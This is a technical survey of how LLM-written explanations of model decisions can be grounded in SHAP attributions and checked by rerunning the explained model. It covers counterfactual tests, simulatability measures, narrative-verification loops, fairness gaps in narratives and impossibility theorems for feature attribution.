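# Tying language-model explanations to measured model behaviour and testing counterfactuals before showing them

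## What an explanation can be checked against

Large language models will, on request, write reasons for their own decisions, such as scoring a loan application or flagging a patient, or for decisions made by another model. These explanations usually read well, but they may have nothing to do with what produced the decision. Researchers mainly connect the two either by building the explanation from quantities measured in the model that made the decision, or by running that model again to test the explanation's claims before anyone reads it.

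*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. A model receives a description of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg and predicts a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would need to be different for the model to predict a low risk. The model answers that it would have done so if the patient's blood pressure had been 110.

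That answer is a claim about the model, not about cardiology. It is true if the same model outputs "low risk" when 110 replaces 135 in the same description, which anyone with access to the model can check in a few seconds. Most explanations are harder to check. If the model had written that it predicted high risk "mainly because of his blood pressure", no single run would show whether this was true, and someone would first have to decide what measurement "mainly because" stands for.

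### Faithful and plausible explanations

The explained model is the one whose decision needs explaining, and the explaining model is the language model that writes the explanation. In the clinic, one model does both jobs, so its answer is a self-explanation. At a bank, the explained model might be a small scoring formula, and the explaining model a chatbot that drafts the letter to the applicant. Any test of the explanation has to run on the explained model, because how well-informed the letter sounds is not evidence of whether it is accurate.

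Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote is their example of a system that can be plausible without being faithful. It learns to sound like those people, but nothing in its training connects it to the model it is supposed to explain. They also describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, the worst explanation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful.

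They argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. Usefulness does not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model reached its output.

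Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be perfectly faithful, and asked the field to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful also needs to specify what it is faithful to, because a paragraph can match a table of measurements exactly and still misdescribe the model if the table is wrong.

Much of the doubt about self-explanations goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which used adversarial prompts to expose unfaithful chain-of-thought explanations (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) adds reasons to expect this problem: a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to any account of how it reached that answer, and asking for an explanation can itself change the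 answer.

Better prompting does not obviously help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of asking models for edits that would change their own decisions. A rationale-based prompt produced smaller edits that better matched the evidence people had marked, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

### What there is to measure

An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, such as how many points of a patient's predicted risk come from his blood pressure and how many from his age. An input ablation removes part of the input, such as the patient's blood pressure, and reruns the model. Activation patching changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. For example, an experimenter can overwrite one activation with its value from a run on a patient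 with a blood pressure of 110, let the computation continue, and see whether the output changes to "low". Ablation and patching are both interventions, meaning deliberate changes made to see their effect on the output.

The best-known attribution is the SHAP value, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule from game theory, due to Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output:

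$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features (say age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol), and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The sum runs over every group $S$ of the other features, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have this patient's values. The method fills in the remaining features with values from other cases and averages the results. The square bracket is therefore the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the group.

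The fraction is the probability that, if the patient's features were revealed one at a time in random order, exactly the members of $S$ would be revealed before feature $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is revealed, over all possible orders. The scores for one patient add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the model's output for him minus its average output. Each score takes eight comparisons with four features and more than five hundred million with thirty, so software usually estimates the scores.

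The value of $v(S)$ depends on what the model receives in place of the missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the usual replacements for removed words (zeros, random tokens, arbitrary masks) make inputs unlike anything in the model's training, so the measured change reflects how the model extrapolates and may have little to do with the feature. The objection seems right, although the paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains models to cope with removed inputs and so has an interest in making it. Ablation can also mislead by showing no change. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to language models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed from the text.

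A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the activations. A probe for "high blood pressure" can be perfectly accurate even if blood pressure has no effect on the model's predictions. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention, in which researchers overwrite the activation and check whether the prediction changes. The test is informative only if the new activation stays within a range that the model actually produces.

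Madsen and colleagues turn all this into a definition that someone can check. An attribution implies a prediction: remove this word and the output score will change by $\hat{\Delta}\ell$. An experimenter removes the word and observes a change $\Delta\ell$. The attribution is faithful to the model, for a stated family of interventions, if

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$, and if training prepared the model for inputs or activations changed in that way. The tolerance gives faithfulness something like the scale that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. It also makes every claim of faithfulness relative to the interventions somebody chose to try.

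### Counterfactual explanations

The sentence about a pressure of 110 is a counterfactual explanation, a type that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) defined for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their loan example, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted the loan at £45,000. More generally, a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different, stated score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

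As mathematics this is a minimisation under a constraint:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $f$ is the explained model, $x$ the original input, $y'$ the desired output, and $d$ a measure of the distance between two inputs. A changed input $x'$ is valid if it satisfies the constraint, meaning that $f$ outputs $y'$ on it. It is minimal if it is valid and no other valid input is closer to $x$. A pressure of 110 might be valid for the patient but not minimal, because 128 would have been enough.

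To solve the problem for a neural network, Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and search for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes the gap between the output and the target, and the second penalizes distance from the original input. One solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

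A single run of the explained model is usually enough to check validity. Establishing minimality requires showing that no closer input is also valid. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues managed this by using a small set of possible inputs. Their heart-disease task has four features and 1,936 possible patients, so they could run the model on every one. Free text has too many possible inputs to check this way.

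The answer also depends heavily on $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two real values, the closest counterfactual kept race unchanged and gave the student an exam score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have. When they scaled each feature by how much it varies among students, the same network gave a counterfactual with an exam score of 34.1 and a grade-point average of 2.9. For general use, they suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their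 median), partly because this tends to leave most features unchanged.

A valid counterfactual shows one way the output depends on the input but does not reveal the others. In the same experiment, counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which shows that the network's prediction for them depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

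### Why the test needs a fresh context

The claim has to be tested in a fresh context, a new run that contains neither the earlier answer nor the request for a counterfactual. If the clinician types "now suppose his pressure is 110" into the same conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier prediction, the request and its own statement that the prediction would be low. The output then depends on all of that text, but the claim concerns the patient's description alone, and the input for the next patient with a pressure of 110 won't include this conversation.

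Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much a check on a model's counterfactuals depends on whether the earlier exchange is still in context. In one task, a model solves a school mathematics problem and then rewrites it so that the answer becomes a different, given number. Mistral Small 24B, an open model, never reached the given number when it solved its rewritten problems in a fresh context, but reached it 86% of the time with the earlier exchange left in. The effect reversed when the researchers had the model first pick out the parts of the problem behind its answer and then edit only those. It then reached the number roughly three quarters of the time in a fresh context and 1% of the time with the exchange left in. Because the direction of the bias depends on the prompt, nobody can correct for it afterwards.

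A single fresh run may not be enough either, since a language model's output can vary on identical input and change with small differences in wording. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of their tasks, predicting income from age and education, in fifty different wordings. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to the other. A minimal counterfactual lies at that boundary by construction, so it needs repeated runs more than a larger change does.

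### Grounding and verification

Grounding means writing an explanation from quantities measured in the model being explained, rather than from a language model's guesses. Verification means testing a claim in the explanation against the model being explained before showing the claim to anyone. A careful system does both, so they are easy to confuse, but a system can do one without the other.

Suppose a program computes SHAP values for the patient and passes the table to a language model, which writes: "Blood pressure raised the predicted risk more than any other factor. At 110, the prediction would have been low." The explanation is grounded, and its first sentence may report the table correctly. The second sentence is a guess, because the table describes a patient with a pressure of 135 and nobody has computed the predicted risk at 110. Even the first sentence can be wrong if the language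 model misreports the table. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that language models over-interpret such tables, leave things out and invent causal claims, and they want a verification step in any system that turns these tables into prose.

Without the table, the explaining model has no information about the explained model, and it proposes 110 because its training data describe that as a healthy blood pressure. A program substitutes the number, runs the explained model in a fresh context, and gets "low". This verifies the claim, even though the claim had no grounding in measured behaviour. But if the explanation also says that the model relies on blood pressure above all else, the run has not tested that, because a model that relies much more on age could still flip at 110.

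### Predicting the model from its explanation

People often want an explanation to help them predict what the model will do with the next case, as well as to say something true about one changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures this as counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs.

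When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question.

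To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues have a language model write related questions. An observer infers from the explanation what the explained model would answer, and sets aside questions on which the explanation implies nothing. The explained model then answers the questions that remain, a set $C^{*}$, and the explanation's precision is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^{*}|} \sum_{x' \in C^{*}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = f(x')\bigr]$$

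where $h(x')$ is the observer's prediction, $f(x')$ the model's actual output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A companion measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^{*}$. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general (and no more likely to be precise).

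GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84% on yes/no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were (0.012), while the raters' correlation with one another was 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not improve precision.

Precision is a weak measure on its own because an observer who knows the model's original answer can predict a fair amount without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation. Explanations helped both human observers and language models. The weaker of two observer models gained about 0.30 in accuracy and the stronger about 0.15. The gain also varied with how the researchers had built the changed questions,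 so a simulatability score depends on the observer and the test set as well as the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for the starting point by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. The researchers took their changed inputs from real records that differ from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Self-explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. They also improved observers' predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues read this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own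 workings that an outside observer with the same training data lacks.

That is the best evidence so far that self-explanations carry information about the models that write them, but the evidence is about averages. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

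## Turning attribution tables into prose and checking the prose

GPT-5.2 had no measurements of its own behaviour to work from when it explained why the car should drive on. But when a language model turns a SHAP table into a paragraph, someone can at least compare the paragraph with the table.

Researchers call these paragraphs narratives. They exist because a bank customer can do little with a SHAP value of +0.135. David Martens and colleagues reported in 2025 that lay readers and experts both preferred narratives to the SHAP output. Other work looked for ways to check whether the narratives are right. In 2024 Alexandra Zytek and colleagues built Explingo, in which one language model narrates the table and another grades the result. In the same year Timour Ichmoukhamedov, James Hinns and Martens replaced the grade with a comparison: a language model lists what the narrative claims about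 each feature, and a program compares the list with the table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, put that comparison inside a loop, so that errors go back to the narrator for correction. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

### From table to paragraph and back

The explained models here are random forests, classifiers that pool the votes of many decision trees. For each case, a program prepares a table with one row per feature, giving the feature's meaning, value in this case, average value and SHAP value. The feature with the largest absolute SHAP value comes first. A language model, the narrator, turns the table into at most ten sentences that state the prediction and describe the four most important features.

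One narrative about a student's chances of passing contained three errors. It gave 5 for how often the student goes out, but the table had 4. It described weekend drinking as improving the student's chances, although the SHAP value was negative. It also swapped the importance ranks of going out and past failures.

To find such errors, a language model that sees the narrative but not the table records each feature's rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value. The value stays blank if the narrative gives only a phrase like "many absences" instead of an exact number. Ordinary code then compares each entry with the table. For the student, it reports a wrong rank and value for going out, a wrong rank for past failures and a wrong sign for weekend drinking. The narrator revises its previous text using this report and the original table. In the simpler versions of the system,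 the cycle stops when the code finds no more errors or after a set number of rounds.

The score for ranks, and likewise for signs and for values, is the share of correct entries:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the number of narratives, $n$ the number of features in each (four), and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the entry for feature $j$ in narrative $i$ matches the table and 0 if it does not. A blank value counts as a match, so a narrator can avoid value errors by being vague. A perfect score means that a narrative is faithful to the table, which He and Martens assume is faithful to the random forest.

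### How many errors the loop removes

They took 20 cases from each of five datasets, covering exam results, football man-of-the-match awards, German credit ratings, diabetes and stroke. To give every system the same starting point, they had an older DeepSeek model narrate all 100 cases four times and kept the worst set. In that set, 31 narratives contained at least one error. Counted singly, errors were rarer: of the 400 feature descriptions, about 40 had the wrong rank, 17 the wrong sign and 4 the wrong value. (One swap produces two rank errors.)

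He and Martens compared five designs. In the basic design, the narrator learns only which features are wrong and whether the error is in the rank, sign or value. Two designs add a critic that spells out each correction, such as changing an influence from positive to negative. A fixed rule writes these corrections, and in one version a language model then condenses them. The remaining two designs have a critic plus a coherence agent, a language model that suggests edits to improve the text's flow without seeing the table. They ran each design with five language models, using the same model for every job within a run.

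The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic design. By its own reading, it started with 30 faulty narratives, had 6 after one revision and 3 after two. This is the 90% cut that the paper reports after three rounds, which include the unrevised narratives as a round. (The starting count is 30 here and 31 above because a language model can read the same text differently from one run to the next.)

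The table below shows how many of the 100 narratives still had reported errors at the end. The number before each arrow comes from a single model reading the narratives, and the number after it from all five models reading them and voting.

| Model | Basic | Critic, condensed by a language model | Critic, rule only | Coherence agent and condensed critic | Coherence agent and rule-only critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
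| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 → 1 | 9 → 6 | 8 → 6 | 28 → 23 | 25 → 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 → 4 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 8 | 25 → 17 | 24 → 14 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 → 7 | 8 → 3 | 5 → 8 | 47 → 40 | 41 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 → 15 | 5 → 9 | 7 → 7 | 21 → 23 | 24 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 → 15 | 13 → 7 | 12 → 8 | 28 → 26 | 35 → 27 |

Claude and GPT-5 could fix the narratives from a list of errors alone, probably because they looked up the right entries in the table. The other three models needed explicit corrections. He and Martens blamed unclear feedback for ten of the 14 faulty narratives that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left in the basic design.

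Asking for smoother prose undid much of the gain. With Mistral Medium 3.1, the share of correct ranks fell from 90% to 75%. In one credit narrative, the coherence agent suggested moving a sentence about other instalment plans to group all the factors in the borrower's favour, which would have put the factors out of rank order. It could also suggest reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense.

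The 90% figure is partly due to the poor starting set. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote its own first drafts, 98% of the ranks were correct before any revision, and all were correct after one revision with the rule-only critic. Longer narratives were harder to get right. With eight features instead of four, Claude and the same critic raised the share of correct ranks from 75% to 94%, while Llama 3.3 70B ended with 80%.

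### Errors in the reading

Every number in that table depends on a language model reading the narratives correctly, and it sometimes flags errors that aren't there. One football narrative described its features in the right order but called the effect of possession slight and the effect of attempts on goal minor. Those words don't show which effect is larger, so the model recorded the wrong ranks. In the basic design, Claude happened to fix this by writing that possession was the second most impactful factor, which is also clearer for a human reader.

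False alarms limit what more revision can achieve. He and Martens ran the rule-only critic for ten rounds with each of the five models, after which 27 narratives still had reported errors. They examined these and judged 23 to be false alarms. In the other four, the narrator had introduced the least important feature with words like "most critically". The critic repeatedly flagged the sentence order, which was already correct, so the misleading wording was never fixed.

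Voting was meant to reduce these mistakes. All five models read each narrative, and the code takes the majority answer for each rank, sign and value. This reduced faulty narratives in Claude's basic design to one in 100 and helped the weaker readers most, at about three times the cost for Claude. But overall accuracy fell in five of the 25 combinations, three of them with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Eighteen false alarms that remained after the vote in Claude's runs suggest why. The correct reading lost three to two in ten of them and four to one in another four, and no model read the last four correctly. DeepSeek had read 13 of the 18 correctly, so adding four weaker readers made its results worse.

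A missed error is more serious than a false alarm, because the loop stops as soon as the check finds no errors. There were too many passing narratives for He and Martens to read by hand, so they relied on the earlier validation by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which a reader built on GPT-4o raised false alarms but missed no errors. That result is encouraging, but it came from a different model reading different texts. The system also uses the same check to decide when to stop revising and to calculate the final score, so "3 in 100" is the number of narratives that its own check still reported as faulty, and an independent reader might find more.

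### When the table contradicts common sense

In some sign errors, the narrator replaces a surprising effect with a plausible one. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered it. The narrator's version is more believable as a statement about education, but it is false as an explanation of the random forest, and it hides the sort of odd behaviour that people would want an explanation to reveal.

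In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens and to whom. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering refused credit, refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes and rejection from law school. The random forests that made the decisions had no access to protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. Five language models each wrote a narrative of up to 250 words about every decision, covering its three most important features, with no revision afterwards. A sixth model, from a different company than the other five, then read the narratives, and a manual check of 100 found its reading fully correct for 94.

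Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of the signs right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%. The two small models did much worse, at 76.2% for Ministral 14B and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The small models made this error on more than half of all favourable features, and Claude made it on 3%.

The clearest case comes from the Saudi employee data, where having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This amount of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), and far more common among employees aged 21 to 30 than among older ones. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature for 37%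 of women and 70% of men, and for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones. Relabelling the younger employees as older, with nothing else changed, only moved accuracy from 34% to 32%, so the model was reacting to years of experience and not to age.

Other errors arose because the table contained no reason for the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, but they still got remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failing. Two Mistral models made up a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Students in poor health had tables like this more often than others (44% against 25%). When the researchers withheld the protected attributes, Ministral 14B got 56% of the signs right for students in poor health and 75% for the rest.

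GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts instead. It told employees with outside job offers that they had few, and then treated this as a weakness. The model altered the value more often when the protected attributes were withheld (20 of 38 such cases) than when they were included (6 of 38). Overall, its stated values for women were 84% correct without the attributes and 96% correct with them.

Neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 produced any of the 19 significant gaps in faithfulness between groups, so using a better narrator removes most of this problem. Checking signs against the table should also help, since He and Martens' code can detect this kind of error. In their runs, revision removed most of the errors that came from common sense, although one about a student remained after every revision by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

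A check on rank, sign and value would miss some of the unequal treatment, because it involved no false statement about the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of the non-white law school applicants that their race and gender had played no part in the decision, against 12% of the white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. This was true, but saying it used up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when Claude was not given the applicant's race. In the student data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and the difference disappeared when it was not given their sex.

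### Coverage and approval

A narrative can describe four features correctly and still leave out much of what influenced the prediction. He and Martens used datasets with 8 to 40 features, and their score does not penalize a narrative for omitting the fifth most important feature, even if it mattered almost as much as the fourth.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, measured omissions directly. Their system predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and writes an explanation for clinicians from the SHAP values, the patient's notes and a small library of medical knowledge. To see how much of the prediction an explanation accounts for, they add up the sizes of the SHAP values it mentions and divide by the total:

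$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in K \cap M} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in K} |\phi_j|}$$

$K$ is the set of features the explanation should cover, $M$ is the set it mentions, and $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$. Coverage averaged 0.942 across 30 explanations generated from the same patient data.

That is high, but the measure is lenient because it counts a mention even if the explanation gets the direction of the effect wrong. When the name, value and direction all had to be correct, the score was 0.718. $K$ also leaves out features with very small SHAP values and 32 numbers that summarise the patient's medical codes, so 0.942 covers only the remaining features. Those 32 numbers influence the prediction, but nobody can translate them into a sentence about the patient.

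Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report a "human-aligned" score of 0.807 for the narratives and 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. No human gave these scores. A language model rated each text on four qualities, and the score is their average:

| Quality | Plain SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
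| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Faithfulness accounts for 0.002 of the narratives' total advantage of 0.249. The rest comes from their being easier to believe, use and understand, which Jacovi and Goldberg would class as plausibility or usefulness. Even the faithfulness rating only records how one language model rated another's text, with no item-by-item comparison. The researchers plan to have clinicians assess the explanations next.

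They report that the language models still added information found in none of the sources, despite explicit rules against it. In some runs, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the record showed neither. As part of their remedy, ordinary code writes out the features, values and effects before the language model starts. This seems sensible, since code can copy numbers from a table without altering them to fit the explanation.

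### Stories about why a feature matters

Most narratives also give reasons. In the football narrative, 22 fouls had hurt the team's chances, probably because a lack of discipline had disrupted its rhythm. For fouls, the table gives only the count and a SHAP value. NEURON's sample explanation attributes a patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. The patient's notes may support that, but it describes the patient rather than the prediction. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution, so a clinician reading the closing summary cannot easily tell what influenced the prediction from what the language model added from medical knowledge.

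He and Martens do collect these reasons. When the language model reads a narrative, it also writes down the assumption behind each feature as a one-sentence claim that someone could check later, but the code does not use these claims. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tried to score such assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, expecting sensible reasons to score lower. This could at best have measured whether a reason is plausible, and it did not work for reasons embedded in whole paragraphs. He and Martens had no more success with it.

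Editing can turn an unchecked reason into a claim about the explained model. In one case, a student's perfect attendance slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator suggested that perfect attendance might be a sign of other, unmeasured factors. The coherence agent flagged this sentence as convoluted and proposed saying that the model associates zero absences with unmeasured risk factors. Both versions give the same rank, sign and value, but the revision turns a guess about the student into a claim about how the random forest works, with no new measurement to support it.

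Advice also goes unchecked. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a loan applicant whose predicted credit risk was 70%, above the 25% limit. Its ranks, signs, values and stated probability are correct. It ends by advising the applicant to ask for a shorter loan, ideally about 18 months instead of 48. The prompt required advice on what to do next, and 18 months was roughly the average among accepted applicants. A SHAP table does not show how changing the loan would affect the prediction, and the system never ran the random forest on an 18-month loan.

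## Why an attribution does not show what change would work

Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice to ask for an 18-month loan went beyond what its SHAP table showed. This is easy to do because "your low income counted against you" sounds much like "earn more and you will get the loan".

### A lender with two requirements

Suppose a lender approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has both enough income and enough collateral, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). All four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 1/4. One applicant has neither enough income nor enough collateral.

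The SHAP value of her income is the average change in the output when her income is revealed, taken over both possible orders of revealing her two features. If income comes first, the output falls from 1/4 to 0, because nobody with insufficient income gets a loan. If collateral comes first, the output has already fallen to 0, and revealing her income changes nothing. The average of −1/4 and 0 is −1/8. Collateral also scores −1/8, and the two scores add up to −1/4, which is her output minus the average output.

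"Low income counted against you" agrees with this table, but "With a higher income, you would have got the loan" is false, because she would still lack collateral. The two scores don't show that she would need both a higher income and collateral.

A second lender offers a quarter of the requested sum for sufficient income and another quarter for sufficient collateral. The same applicant gets nothing, the average output is again 1/4, and each feature again scores −1/8. This time, a higher income alone would get her a quarter of the sum. A language model that explains the two tables receives the same numbers for each, so it cannot tell whether a higher income alone would help.

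The same thing happens with approvals. If either income or collateral is enough for approval and an applicant has both, the average output is 3/4 and each feature scores +1/8. It is fair to say that his income helped, but he could lose either one and still keep the loan.

Mayne and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the model's behaviour around one case) both assume a linear structure, whereas an explanation in words can describe a non-linear one. For example, two separate scores cannot express "you need both". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attributions fail even for some extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the lender that requires both income and collateral, a single score of −1/4 for the two together would at least point the applicant to the pair.

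### The impossibility theorem

The problem extends beyond the lender example. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of methods and models, no way of reading the scores is reliable.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up the way SHAP values do. The proof needs linearity for models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. In such a model, the score a linear method gives a feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

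The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that, for any behaviour near the applicant, it contains models that behave that way there and vary freely further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Some of the cases in the average must also lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

Three models that score loan applicants by income band illustrate how the proof works. The four bands are equally common, and the applicant is in the "modest" band.

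| Model | Low | Modest | Middle | High | Average | SHAP value | Effect of moving to "middle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | none |
| B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the SHAP value at the applicant's score minus the average, which depends on people in every band. So one can choose any model behaviour near the applicant and then adjust the scores elsewhere to make the attribution −0.1 or any other number. The same method works on each feature separately in a model that adds up several one-feature functions. Every possible table of attributions is therefore compatible with a given change helping or not helping.

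Now take any rule for reading attributions, such as "if income has a negative score, predict that a higher income would help". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it predicts "would help" for any model where that is true. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it predicts "would not help" for any model where that is true. Models A and B have identical attributions, so the rule must predict "would help" with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity can be at most $p$ because of B, and its specificity at most $1-p$ because of A. Hence

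$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin that lands on "would help" with probability $p$ reaches exactly this limit without any information about the model. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and most networks that people train presumably behave better than the worst case, so SHAP values may still be useful for them. But the attribution does not show whether a particular network is an exception, and the person asking usually has only one network and one table.

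The theorem does not cover every case. If a reader knows that the model is linear, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the distance of its value from the average, so the reader can work out the weight and predict the effect of any change. Gradients, which are not complete attributions, correctly describe the effect of a very small change, although for a lender with fixed thresholds the gradient is usually zero. The theorem also doesn't limit someone who can run the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once this person has specified the change they care about, evaluating the model on changed inputs gives an answer that improves with the number of runs. For the lender with two requirements, three more runs would show which changes work.

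### Average compared with whom?

The −1/8 in the lender's table also depends on which reference group SHAP compares the applicant with, a choice she never sees. So far the group has been all applicants. If the analyst uses only approved applicants, all of whom have both income and collateral, the average output is 1 and each of the applicant's features scores −1/2. If the analyst uses only refused applicants, the average output is 0 and each feature scores 0, because replacing one feature at a time with another refused applicant's value never produces an approval.

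These numbers are all correct, but they compare her with different groups. They explain why she did worse than applicants in general, worse than successful ones, and no worse than other unsuccessful ones. A letter stating that her income "had no effect on the decision" would match the third table but be seriously misleading. A narrative should therefore name the reference group, even though a check of ranks and signs would not require it.

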